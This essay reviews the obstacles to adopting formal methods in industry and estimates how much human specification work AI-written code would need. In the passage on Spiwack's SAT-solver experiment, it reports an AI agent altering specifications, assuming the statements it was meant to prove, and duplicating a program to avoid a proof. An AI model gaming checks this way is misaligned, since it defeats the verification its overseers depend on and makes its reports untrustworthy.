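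Brooker and Desai name four main barriers: a steep learning curve, the need for specialized expertise, academic tools with unfriendly interfaces, and universities that rarely teach even basic formal reasoning. They add that many experienced developers join AWS without knowing deterministic simulation, a way of testing a distributed system on one thread while controlling its timing, messages and failures. This method needs no mathematical notation, so notation can't be the only reason engineers are slow to adopt rigorous techniques.

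Experts gave a similar list in 2020. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, invited 170 people and received 130 answers. Each expert could choose up to 12 obstacles to wider use in industry:

| Obstacle | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods do not fit the industrial design process | 66.9% |
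| The learning curve is steep | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Costs are too high, with no immediate benefit | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to quality work better | 13.1% |

Half of the experts thought that universities give too little attention to teaching formal methods, and only two thought they give too much. A majority, 58.5 percent, expected formal methods to pay for themselves in the medium and long term, and 15.4 percent expected an immediate profit. But these experts are prominent in the field, including three Turing Award winners, and many of them teach formal methods or build the tools, so they have reason to blame engineers' training more than the methods. An engineer who tried a tool and gave up might rate the cost much higher.

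*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018) reports a survey of 216 people. Half were practitioners or consultants in industry, but only 23 counted as "pure practitioners". Respondents intended to use formal methods more but found them difficult, and skills and education were again among the main challenges.

Brugger and colleagues approached 56 people and interviewed 30, but excluded one interview because the person lacked relevant experience. They asked about proofs of code, so their results bear on Dafny and Lean more than on TLA+:

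| Difficulty | Interviews, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Verification requires a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Automated verifiers are slow | 16 |
| Explaining the work to non-experts is hard | 15 |
| Tools have a steep learning curve | 12 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain as code changes | 12 |

Of the 30 interviewees, 17 helped develop tools they used, and only three described themselves as software developers or proof engineers. However, 27 interviews covered industry projects. The study is therefore good evidence about the problems that verification specialists face at companies, but much weaker about service engineers.

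The main complaints about TLA+ that Bögli and colleagues found in the 16 papers were the learning curve and the difficulty of choosing the right level of abstraction. The blog post *TLA+ is hard to learn* (2018), by an admirer of the language, lists three hurdles for newcomers: thinking of a system as a state machine, describing it with mathematics, and learning the symbols. A friendlier notation would mostly help with the symbols.

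Studies from 2026 suggest that difficulties continue after people have learned the notation. In *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026), nine participants (56.3 percent, which implies a sample of only 16) said the hardest part of learning was working out why a proof search was slow or never ended. *SoK* (2026) surveyed practitioners of zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. Their main barriers were the burden of fitting tools into existing work, tools that don't support the languages they use, and the effort of writing specifications. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (2026) reports incomplete documentation and terms that mean different things in different tools.

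### Two to three weeks in 2014, a struggle in 2025

Newcombe and colleagues reported in 2014 that engineers learned TLA+ and got useful results in two to three weeks. This seems to conflict with Brooker and Desai's statement in 2025 that many engineers struggled with it. Marc Brooker co-wrote both accounts, so the disagreement isn't simply between supporters and critics.

Both statements can be true because one is about the early engineers who succeeded and the other is about those who encountered TLA+ as its use spread beyond the first teams.

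The obvious explanation is that the first users were volunteers with a pressing problem, and much of the evidence fits this. Brooker and Deardeuff taught themselves TLA+ after hearing about it, and Munteanu began with a bug his team already knew about. Lamport quotes a programmer outside Amazon, Rico, who expected to struggle for days but modelled an algorithm, found its fault and checked the repair within half a day. Rico used PlusCal and found plain TLA+ "cumbersome".

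Two cases complicate this explanation. After Zhang's success at S3, managers recommended TLA+ to other teams. Engineers on those teams also wrote useful specifications, though not all of them had discovered the language for themselves. At Microsoft, Cheng Huang's team had no pressing problem when it specified a data structure for practice, but the model checker still found a violation.

Help from colleagues may also have mattered. Zhang taught the other S3 engineers to write their first specifications, whereas AWS's 2023 account describes a typical user who learns alone. MongoDB's two workshops also suggest that support affects how quickly people start, though much of the help at the second came from Claude Code.

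Brooker and Desai themselves blame the mathematical character of TLA+. A mistake that Kuppe uses in his class at Microsoft shows how this can trip up a programmer. The class first combines a model's possible steps with "and". For the shared counter, that would give:

```
Next == Read("A") /\ Read("B")
```

A programmer might take this to mean that A can read and B can read. As a formula, it describes a single step that satisfies both actions. `Read("A")` requires that only A's position change, and `Read("B")` requires that only B's change, so no such step exists. The model never leaves its starting state, and the checker finds no violation of the property. The correct formula uses "or". Writing in PlusCal or P avoids this mistake.

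The notation is probably part of the answer, but PlusCal was available from the beginning, and the early engineers used it for four of the six components they listed. P could have provided a better test, because if engineers from similar teams learned it much faster, the notation would be the likely cause. But AWS has published neither learning times for P nor a count of people who gave up on either language.

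Later tasks may also have been harder, or less suited to TLA+. The early engineers specified replication protocols and other compact algorithms in which rare orders of events matter. Brooker and Desai don't describe the tasks of those who struggled, so this explanation is untested.

Self-selection is the best-supported explanation for most of the difference, and help from colleagues probably accounts for some of it.

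### Where the faults lay

A specification can expose a fault in the design, the code or the documentation, or turn out to be wrong itself:

| Fault in | Published counts | What exposed most of them |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 in AWS's six components; "several" in S3's consistency work | Model checking |
| Code | 83 in C Common; 14 in ShardStore; at least 13 in Cedar; 6 in CCF; 1 in Realm Sync | Model checking, random tests and log checks |
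| Documentation | 2 for Cosmos DB; uncounted for the Rust library and one AWS algorithm | Writing the specification |
| The specification | 20 for the authorization engine; at least 3 for WiredTiger; 2 for ShardStore; 1 for Cedar | Comparison with running code |

The boundaries between the rows are not always clear. CCF's developers had changed the Raft protocol so much that their code was in effect the design. Seven of Cedar's disagreements fit no row because the published list doesn't show whether the model or the Rust code was at fault.

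Defects also differ in severity, so a larger count doesn't mean a better result. Only two of the 83 issues in C Common were severe, while a single DynamoDB bug could have lost customers' data. The method limits which defects an author can find. A TLA+ model that isn't linked to the code won't reveal a typing mistake in the program, and a memory-safety contract won't reveal that a protocol loses data.

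The last row totals at least 26 specification errors, nearly all of which engineers found by comparing the specification with a running program. The early AWS engineers reported no such errors, but they had no such comparison to reveal them. A specification with no known errors may therefore be untested. Reviewing a specification by eye is also difficult, since one of Brugger's interviewees found that "specifications are harder to understand than the code".

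Munteanu's team, CCF's developers and Gustafson, who worked on Kafka, all got their first repair wrong. Gustafson's contained a subtle bug, and he doubted that his colleagues would have caught it until much later without the model checker. This is a strong practical reason to keep a model after using it to find a first bug.

Evidence that a fault found by modelling would have affected users is rare, but there is an example from Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine. In Lamport's collection, Hillel Wayne recounts that David Turner modelled part of version 6.2 in TLA+ in March 2018 and found a bug that no user had reported. The developers fixed it in the next version. A user still running 6.2.4 later reported a strange fault whose cause exactly matched the bug in the model.

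### What the published record leaves out

Most of the accounts come from people who wrote the specifications, work for the company or build the tools. TLA+ advocates are also a small group. *2025 TLA+ Community Event* (2025) describes a gathering of about 20 people, most of whom the writer already knew. These accounts are reliable when they report a bug that a tool printed step by step, and some readers can check the public specifications. They are less reliable about what an average team would gain.

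Lamport notes that companies rarely discuss their engineering methods and almost always keep their specifications private. AWS had more than 100 TLA+ models by 2023, but its engineers published line counts and bugs for only six components. Oracle has written hundreds of TLA+ specifications for dozens of cloud services, but Lamport's collection describes only one of those projects in any detail. People outside these companies therefore can't tell how many of the other specifications revealed no bugs.

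Abandoned attempts are even harder to find, although MongoDB did report its failed trace checking. Bögli and colleagues warn that few papers describe limitations that make TLA+ impractical, so their review probably leans towards success stories. The 16 papers they reviewed also don't independently confirm the cases in the table, because they include several of the same accounts from Amazon, Microsoft and MongoDB, and seven of them cite the Amazon engineers.

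The surveys have similar gaps. *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025) sent its questionnaire to 15 students on a formal methods course and looked for other respondents through LinkedIn profiles that listed verification skills, social media, personal contacts and a verification tool's mailing list. This is a sensible way to find people who know such languages, but it will miss most of those who tried one briefly and stopped using it.

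No company in the table had two comparable teams build the same component, one with a specification and one without. Munteanu's first model comes closest to such a comparison, because his team already knew how long ordinary methods had taken to find the bug. But he chose a problem that he knew contained a bug, so the case can't show how often a specification would find one.

Controlled experiments exist only on a much smaller scale. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students with six weeks' experience of Dafny each completed six short tasks, such as specifying a function that finds the smallest number in an array. They did three tasks with an AI tool and three by hand, in two groups that swapped tasks to allow for differences in skill. The experiment compares two ways of writing a specification, whereas most companies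 face a choice between specification and more testing.

Most effort figures are estimates in weeks or months. The main exception is SymCert, on which Torlak logged 663 hours. No published log covers a service engineer's work from the first lesson to a finished specification.

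## What the record predicts for AI-written code

The published effort figures are few and mostly rough, but they allow an estimate of how much human work remains when AI writes the code and the proofs. That work could be large, because AI has greatly increased the amount of code that people might want to specify. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports, from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. From July through September, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution or state how much of the code reaches production unedited, so useful output may have grown by less.

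If the human time needed for specification grew in proportion to the amount of code, an engineer who spent one hour a week writing specifications in 2024 would now need more than 45. Either AI must write much of the specification too, or people will specify a smaller share of the code they ship.

### If AI did all the proving

On SymCert, Torlak logged 158 hours of modelling and 505 hours of proof. Suppose that AI had written every proof without any human help and that nothing else had changed. The human work would have fallen from 663 hours to 158, a factor of about 4.2. In general, if a project needs S hours of specification and P hours of proof, removing the proof work reduces the total by a factor of

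(S + P) / S

A faster prover cannot improve on this factor. Only a reduction in S can. The other times that Torlak published give very different results:

| Work | Specification or modelling | Proof | Reduction if proofs were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymCert | 158 hours | 505 hours | 4.2 times |
| Five analyses built with SymCert | under 1 hour | 7 hours | at least 8 times |
| Dates in Cedar, then in SymCert | 26 days | 8 days | 1.3 times |

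The last row counts all the work on Cedar as specification and all the work on SymCert as proof, although each included some of the other. Even so, the pattern is plausible. Proofs that take no human effort help most when everyone already agrees on what the software should do, as with the five analyses, and least when people still have to decide that, as with the dates.

The factor of 4.2 could be too low, because SymCert's models are working programs and AI could write much of them too. It could also be too high, because people who leave the proofs to AI still have to supervise it. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes an experiment with a small SAT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true. Spiwack, who has a doctorate and long experience with the proof assistant Rocq, wrote the specifications and left nearly all the code and all the proofs to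 an AI agent.

The solver's specification was simple, but proving it required an invariant about 50 lines long. Spiwack wrote the invariant and forgot parts of it, and the agent took a long time to prove statements or discover that they were unprovable. The agent also changed specifications and assumed statements it was supposed to prove. Once it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a rewrite was correct. Spiwack found the method considerably faster than writing a program and its proof by hand, but no faster than writing the program without a proof. This was one small project, and Spiwack's employer sells related services, but it shows that an expert can still spend a lot of time on a proof when an agent writes it.

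### 47 people for a million lines a month

A second calculation starts from the amount of code:

1. Cedar's Lean model has 1,673 lines and its production code 15,693, or about 0.107 lines of model for each line of code. At that ratio, a million lines of new code would need about 106,600 lines of model.
2. Torlak wrote SymCert's 2,239 lines of model in 158 hours, or about 14 lines an hour. At that speed, 106,600 lines would take about 7,500 hours.
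3. If a full-time employee works 160 hours a month, a company that produces a million lines every month would need 47 people to specify them.

AI can already produce code at this rate. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. At that pace, five such projects in parallel would produce a million lines in four weeks for less than $200,000. Divided among 47 specifiers, that is about $4,300 each, less than a US software engineer usually earns in a month. On these assumptions, specifying the code would cost more than generating it.

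The estimate changes a great deal with figures from other projects:

| Assumption changed | Lines of model | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106,600 | 47 |
| Cedar's ratio, without the parser that nobody modelled | 144,500 | 64 |
| Cedar's ratio, with 31,391 further lines of Rust | 35,500 | 16 |
| ShardStore's ratio of reference models to code | 10,200 | 5 |
| Ratio for CCF's consensus protocol | 521,600 | 230 |
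| Speed of the Realm Sync specification | 106,600 | 34 |
| Speed of adding dates to Cedar, proofs included | 106,600 | 146 |
| Speed of the Cosmos DB specification | 106,600 | about 550 |

The third row uses code that Disselkoen and colleagues list separately from Cedar's main components. The ShardStore row excludes the test code that contains the system's rules for crashes and threads.

The estimate of 47 people is probably too high. Most code never gets a specification, and much of it doesn't need one. If only one line in twenty needed a model like Cedar's, two or three people would be enough. A team can also rewrite code for speed without writing a new specification, as AWS's cryptographers did with multiplication. AI can also draft the models. If people only had to read them, and could check 100 lines an hour, seven people could review 106,600 lines a month. That reading speed is a guess,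 because none of the companies published one.

But the estimate may also be too low. The SymCert speed comes from an expert who had helped design the language the tool analyses. The Cosmos DB and date rows, which include time people spent working out what the system did or should do, give much larger numbers. The calculation also leaves out maintenance, although the model must change whenever the required behaviour does.

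A large company could hire 47 specifiers, but it would be hard for many companies to do so at once. Ten companies would need 470, and Kleppmann guesses that perhaps a few hundred people in the world know how to write proofs about large programs. Writing a specification takes less specialized skill than writing such proofs, so companies could recruit from a larger group, but they would have to train many of their recruits.

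### The case for specification becoming routine

Kleppmann's forecast rests on comparing the cost of proving software correct with the cost of its bugs. The proof of the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or about half a working day per line. For most software, bugs are expected to cost less than such a proof would, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. If AI makes proofs cheap, verification becomes worthwhile for many more programs. Kleppmann also argues that AI increases the need for verification, because he would rather have AI-written code proved correct than reviewed by people.

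He accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, but considers writing one "vastly easier and quicker" than writing the proof by hand. SymCert partly supports this, since modelling took less than a third as long as proof. But even if proofs became free, a company would verify a program only if it expected the bugs to cost more than the specification.

De Moura expects specification to become "the core engineering discipline" and suggests a way to make it easier. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification of a fast one. A person and an AI model write the simple program together, and then AI writes the fast version and proves that the two are equivalent. For a payment system, the simple program could begin like this:

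```
transfer(from, to, amount):
    if balance[from] >= amount then
        balance[from] := balance[from] - amount
        balance[to]   := balance[to] + amount
```

Someone who specifies a transfer by its properties might require that it never change the total amount of money. A program that does nothing would satisfy that property, but it wouldn't match the simple program. Someone who writes the simple program therefore doesn't have to think of a separate property to rule out each kind of wrong answer.

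However, the simple program can be wrong too. Suppose somebody transfers −50 dollars. The condition holds for any account that isn't deeply overdrawn, so the sender gains 50 dollars and the recipient loses 50. The total stays the same, and AI could prove that a much faster program allows the same theft. Someone has to notice that the amount must be positive. The main advantage of de Moura's method is that this is easier to notice in four lines than in a large payment system.

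De Moura's argument also depends on reuse. Once someone has specified and verified a storage engine such as SQLite, which is built into every smartphone, everyone who uses it benefits. A developer who combines verified components can rely on their specifications instead of examining their code. The human work then grows with the number of different components, which is much smaller than the number of lines that AI writes. AWS's experience with cryptographic libraries supports this. The argument is weaker for services, because much of their code exists only to meet one company's requirements.

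He returned to the subject in October, in an interview that Lorica (2026) published as *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*. In a later article about the conversation, Lorica describes how AI agents repeatedly changed the compression library lean-zip to make it faster. Lean rejected any change that broke the proof of one short requirement, that decompression restores the original data, so nobody had to inspect the many changes in detail. Benchmarks showed which of the rest made the library faster. It eventually compressed a 212-megabyte collection of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a Rust library, though other libraries were faster still.

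Brooker and Desai expect AI assistants to make specifications more accessible, much as they have made unit tests easier to write. They also point out that one specification can be worth the effort of writing it several times over, because engineers can use it to check a design, monitor a running service, simulate its behavior under load and supply the right answers for tests. They expect more people to enter the field as more companies use formal methods.

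Some evidence suggests that engineers' work is already moving in this direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Kathy Kam, an AWS engineering director quoted in *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), similarly finds that agents move the focus to planning and design. However, a tool can't check a plan written in English the way it can check a formal specification.

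### Will engineers feel the need?

Sceptics can point to what made engineers write specifications in the past. The risk of losing customers' data led to the specification for DynamoDB, a known bug led to Munteanu's first, and an outage led to the one for Cosmos DB. Growth in hand-written Rust contracts levelled off despite the rewards. There are exceptions, but engineers mostly took up specification when they had a pressing reason, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't give them one.

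Kleppmann argues that AI-written code gives companies a reason to use formal verification, because there is too much of it for people to review carefully. This is a strong argument for a company that would be badly hurt by a mistake. But engineers may respond to the extra code by checking less. De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described accepting all of an AI model's changes without reading them, though Karpathy is more careful with code that matters. When code passes its tests, engineers have little warning of what the tests missed. And when users suffer the consequences of a failure, as Kleppmann notes, developers have less reason to prevent it.

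ShardStore's unit tests and Cedar's release rule gave engineers a reason to maintain the specification whether or not it interested them. A company that wants specifications for AI-written code could similarly make them part of its release process. Someone would still have to write the first version, which took specialists at ShardStore.

Tools may also hide the formal language from engineers. Kiro, Amazon's environment for programming with AI agents, uses the automated solver cvc5 to analyse specifications and generate tests, according to Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*. If such tools work well, engineers could get some of the benefit of formal specifications without learning TLA+ or Lean. They would still have to decide what the system should do when the tool finds that two requirements conflict.

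### Will enough people choose good properties?

The other sceptical argument is that choosing good properties is difficult, as well as learning the notation. Even capable AWS engineers left out important properties, and Wayne found that AI mostly writes obvious ones. If choosing good properties remains a rare skill, AI will let many more people write specifications, but most of those specifications won't be useful.

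Optimists can reply that many programs don't need original properties. Anthropic's rule that a program must exit normally worked for 123 libraries, and de Moura's method replaces a list of properties with a simple program. Both approaches avoid the need for people skilled at writing properties, who are scarce. But a program that exits normally can still give wrong answers, and a simple program that handles one request at a time doesn't define what should happen when a server crashes or two customers change the same data.

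In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, the more a person knew about the subject of the work, the more Claude did in response to each instruction. An engineer who understands payments may therefore get more out of AI than a verification specialist who doesn't. But knowing a subject is different from seeing which unlikely order of events would break a design. The study also mainly measured success by whether people accomplished what they had set out to do, so it doesn't show whether they asked for the right properties.

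Gabriela Moreira, who works on the specification language Quint, takes a position between the two sides. In InfoQ's *Formal Methods for Every Engineer in an AI-Powered Future*, she says that engineers can now ask AI for a first specification of their system, but that humans still have to define correct behaviour. MongoDB's second workshop supports the first claim. The second is harder to test, because people may accept an AI model's definition of correct behaviour without examining it.

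### Mistakes in AI's drafts

A reviewer has to check that an AI-written specification describes the actual code. In one of several studies that Tolmach and Klaus discuss, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of how etcd, a widely used data store, implements Raft. Claude produced essentially the specification in the appendix to the original Raft paper. Claude's specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

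In a specification of ZooKeeper, a service that helps machines coordinate, the error was smaller. The real code stores one vote for each server, so a new vote replaces the old one. The model stored all the votes in a set. If server 1 voted first for A and then for B, the two would contain:

| | After the first vote | After the second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Code | server 1: A | server 1: B |
| Model | (server 1, A) | (server 1, A), (server 1, B) |

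The model could then count a vote that the server had withdrawn. Across leading AI models, the specifications scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

A proof can also succeed because the theorem assumes something impossible. In one test, researchers gave an AI tool the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool wrote a theorem in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem never applies, and a proof assistant accepts it as true. A proof about a company's payment system could succeed in the same way if the theorem assumed an account that can never exist.

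In another study, an AI agent formalized graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of its statements as well-formed, but only 60.5 percent expressed the intended meaning. AI-written contracts for the Rust verifier Verus left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong results and rejected correct ones. AI models that judged these contracts missed a quarter of the failures, so having a second model review the first one's work helps but is not enough.

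Some changes to a statement are harmless but still need explaining. De Moura says that the AI agent chose the one-gigabyte limit in lean-zip's main theorem because it made the proof easier to finish, and that the limit has nothing to do with compression. A reader who saw only the theorem could not tell whether the library fails on larger files or the proof merely doesn't cover them.

AI may become better at specification than these results show, as models have improved quickly. Tools can also catch some of the mistakes. Engineers can run a formal model and the code on the same inputs, as the Cedar and MongoDB teams did. They can also use a solver to check whether any input satisfies a theorem's assumptions, which would expose the error with 3^x = 5. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements apart from the proofs, so that a person can see when an agent changes a statement.

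No tool can check a specification against an intention that nobody has written down. AI could help by explaining a formal statement in ordinary language, as both Kleppmann and de Moura suggest, or by showing examples of what the statement allows. A reviewer who sees that it allows a transfer of −50 dollars will probably object. Microsoft researchers use AI to help prove the cryptographic library SymCrypt correct, but Lorica reports that experts there remain responsible for the important specifications and assumptions.

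### Predictions for the end of 2028

The record supports six predictions that work published by the end of 2028 could confirm or refute.

1. Most new machine-checked proofs that production software computes the right result will cover software with a published standard or an older version to match. Cryptography, compression, file and message formats, and translations of old programs are the likeliest candidates. De Moura's list of what to verify first is similar, but he also includes storage engines. Their behaviour during crashes makes them harder to specify, so they will probably come later. The prediction fails if most of these proofs cover new services that have no such reference.

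2. Far more functions will have proofs that they cannot crash or misuse memory than proofs that they return the right result. One general rule can cover thousands of functions, while the right result usually has to be defined for each one. A large collection of libraries in which most proofs define the results would count against this.

3. AI will write most of the lines in new specifications, but specialists will approve the properties for widely shared libraries. For services, the engineers who run them will choose most of the properties, usually after an outage or before a risky redesign. Change histories and published accounts should show who made these choices. If service engineers routinely specify new features without such a reason, the sceptics were wrong about need.

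4. In projects that log their time, people will spend more hours writing and reviewing specifications than working on proofs. This would reverse the ratio that Torlak recorded. If experts still spend most of their time helping AI finish proofs, the first calculation is too optimistic.

5. Most teams that compare an AI-written model with a running program will find at least one error in the model. Specialists at AWS and MongoDB found such errors in their own work, and AI has more chances to make them because it writes more. A series of careful comparisons that find no errors would be strong evidence that AI needs less supervision.

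6. People with experience of specification will still get better properties out of AI than other engineers will. Researchers could test this by giving both groups the same AI model and the same designs, each with several hidden faults, and counting how many faults their properties catch. The difference should be largest for faults that involve crashes, competing processes or requests that never finish. If the service engineers catch as many as the specialists, companies will need far fewer specialists than the second calculation suggests.
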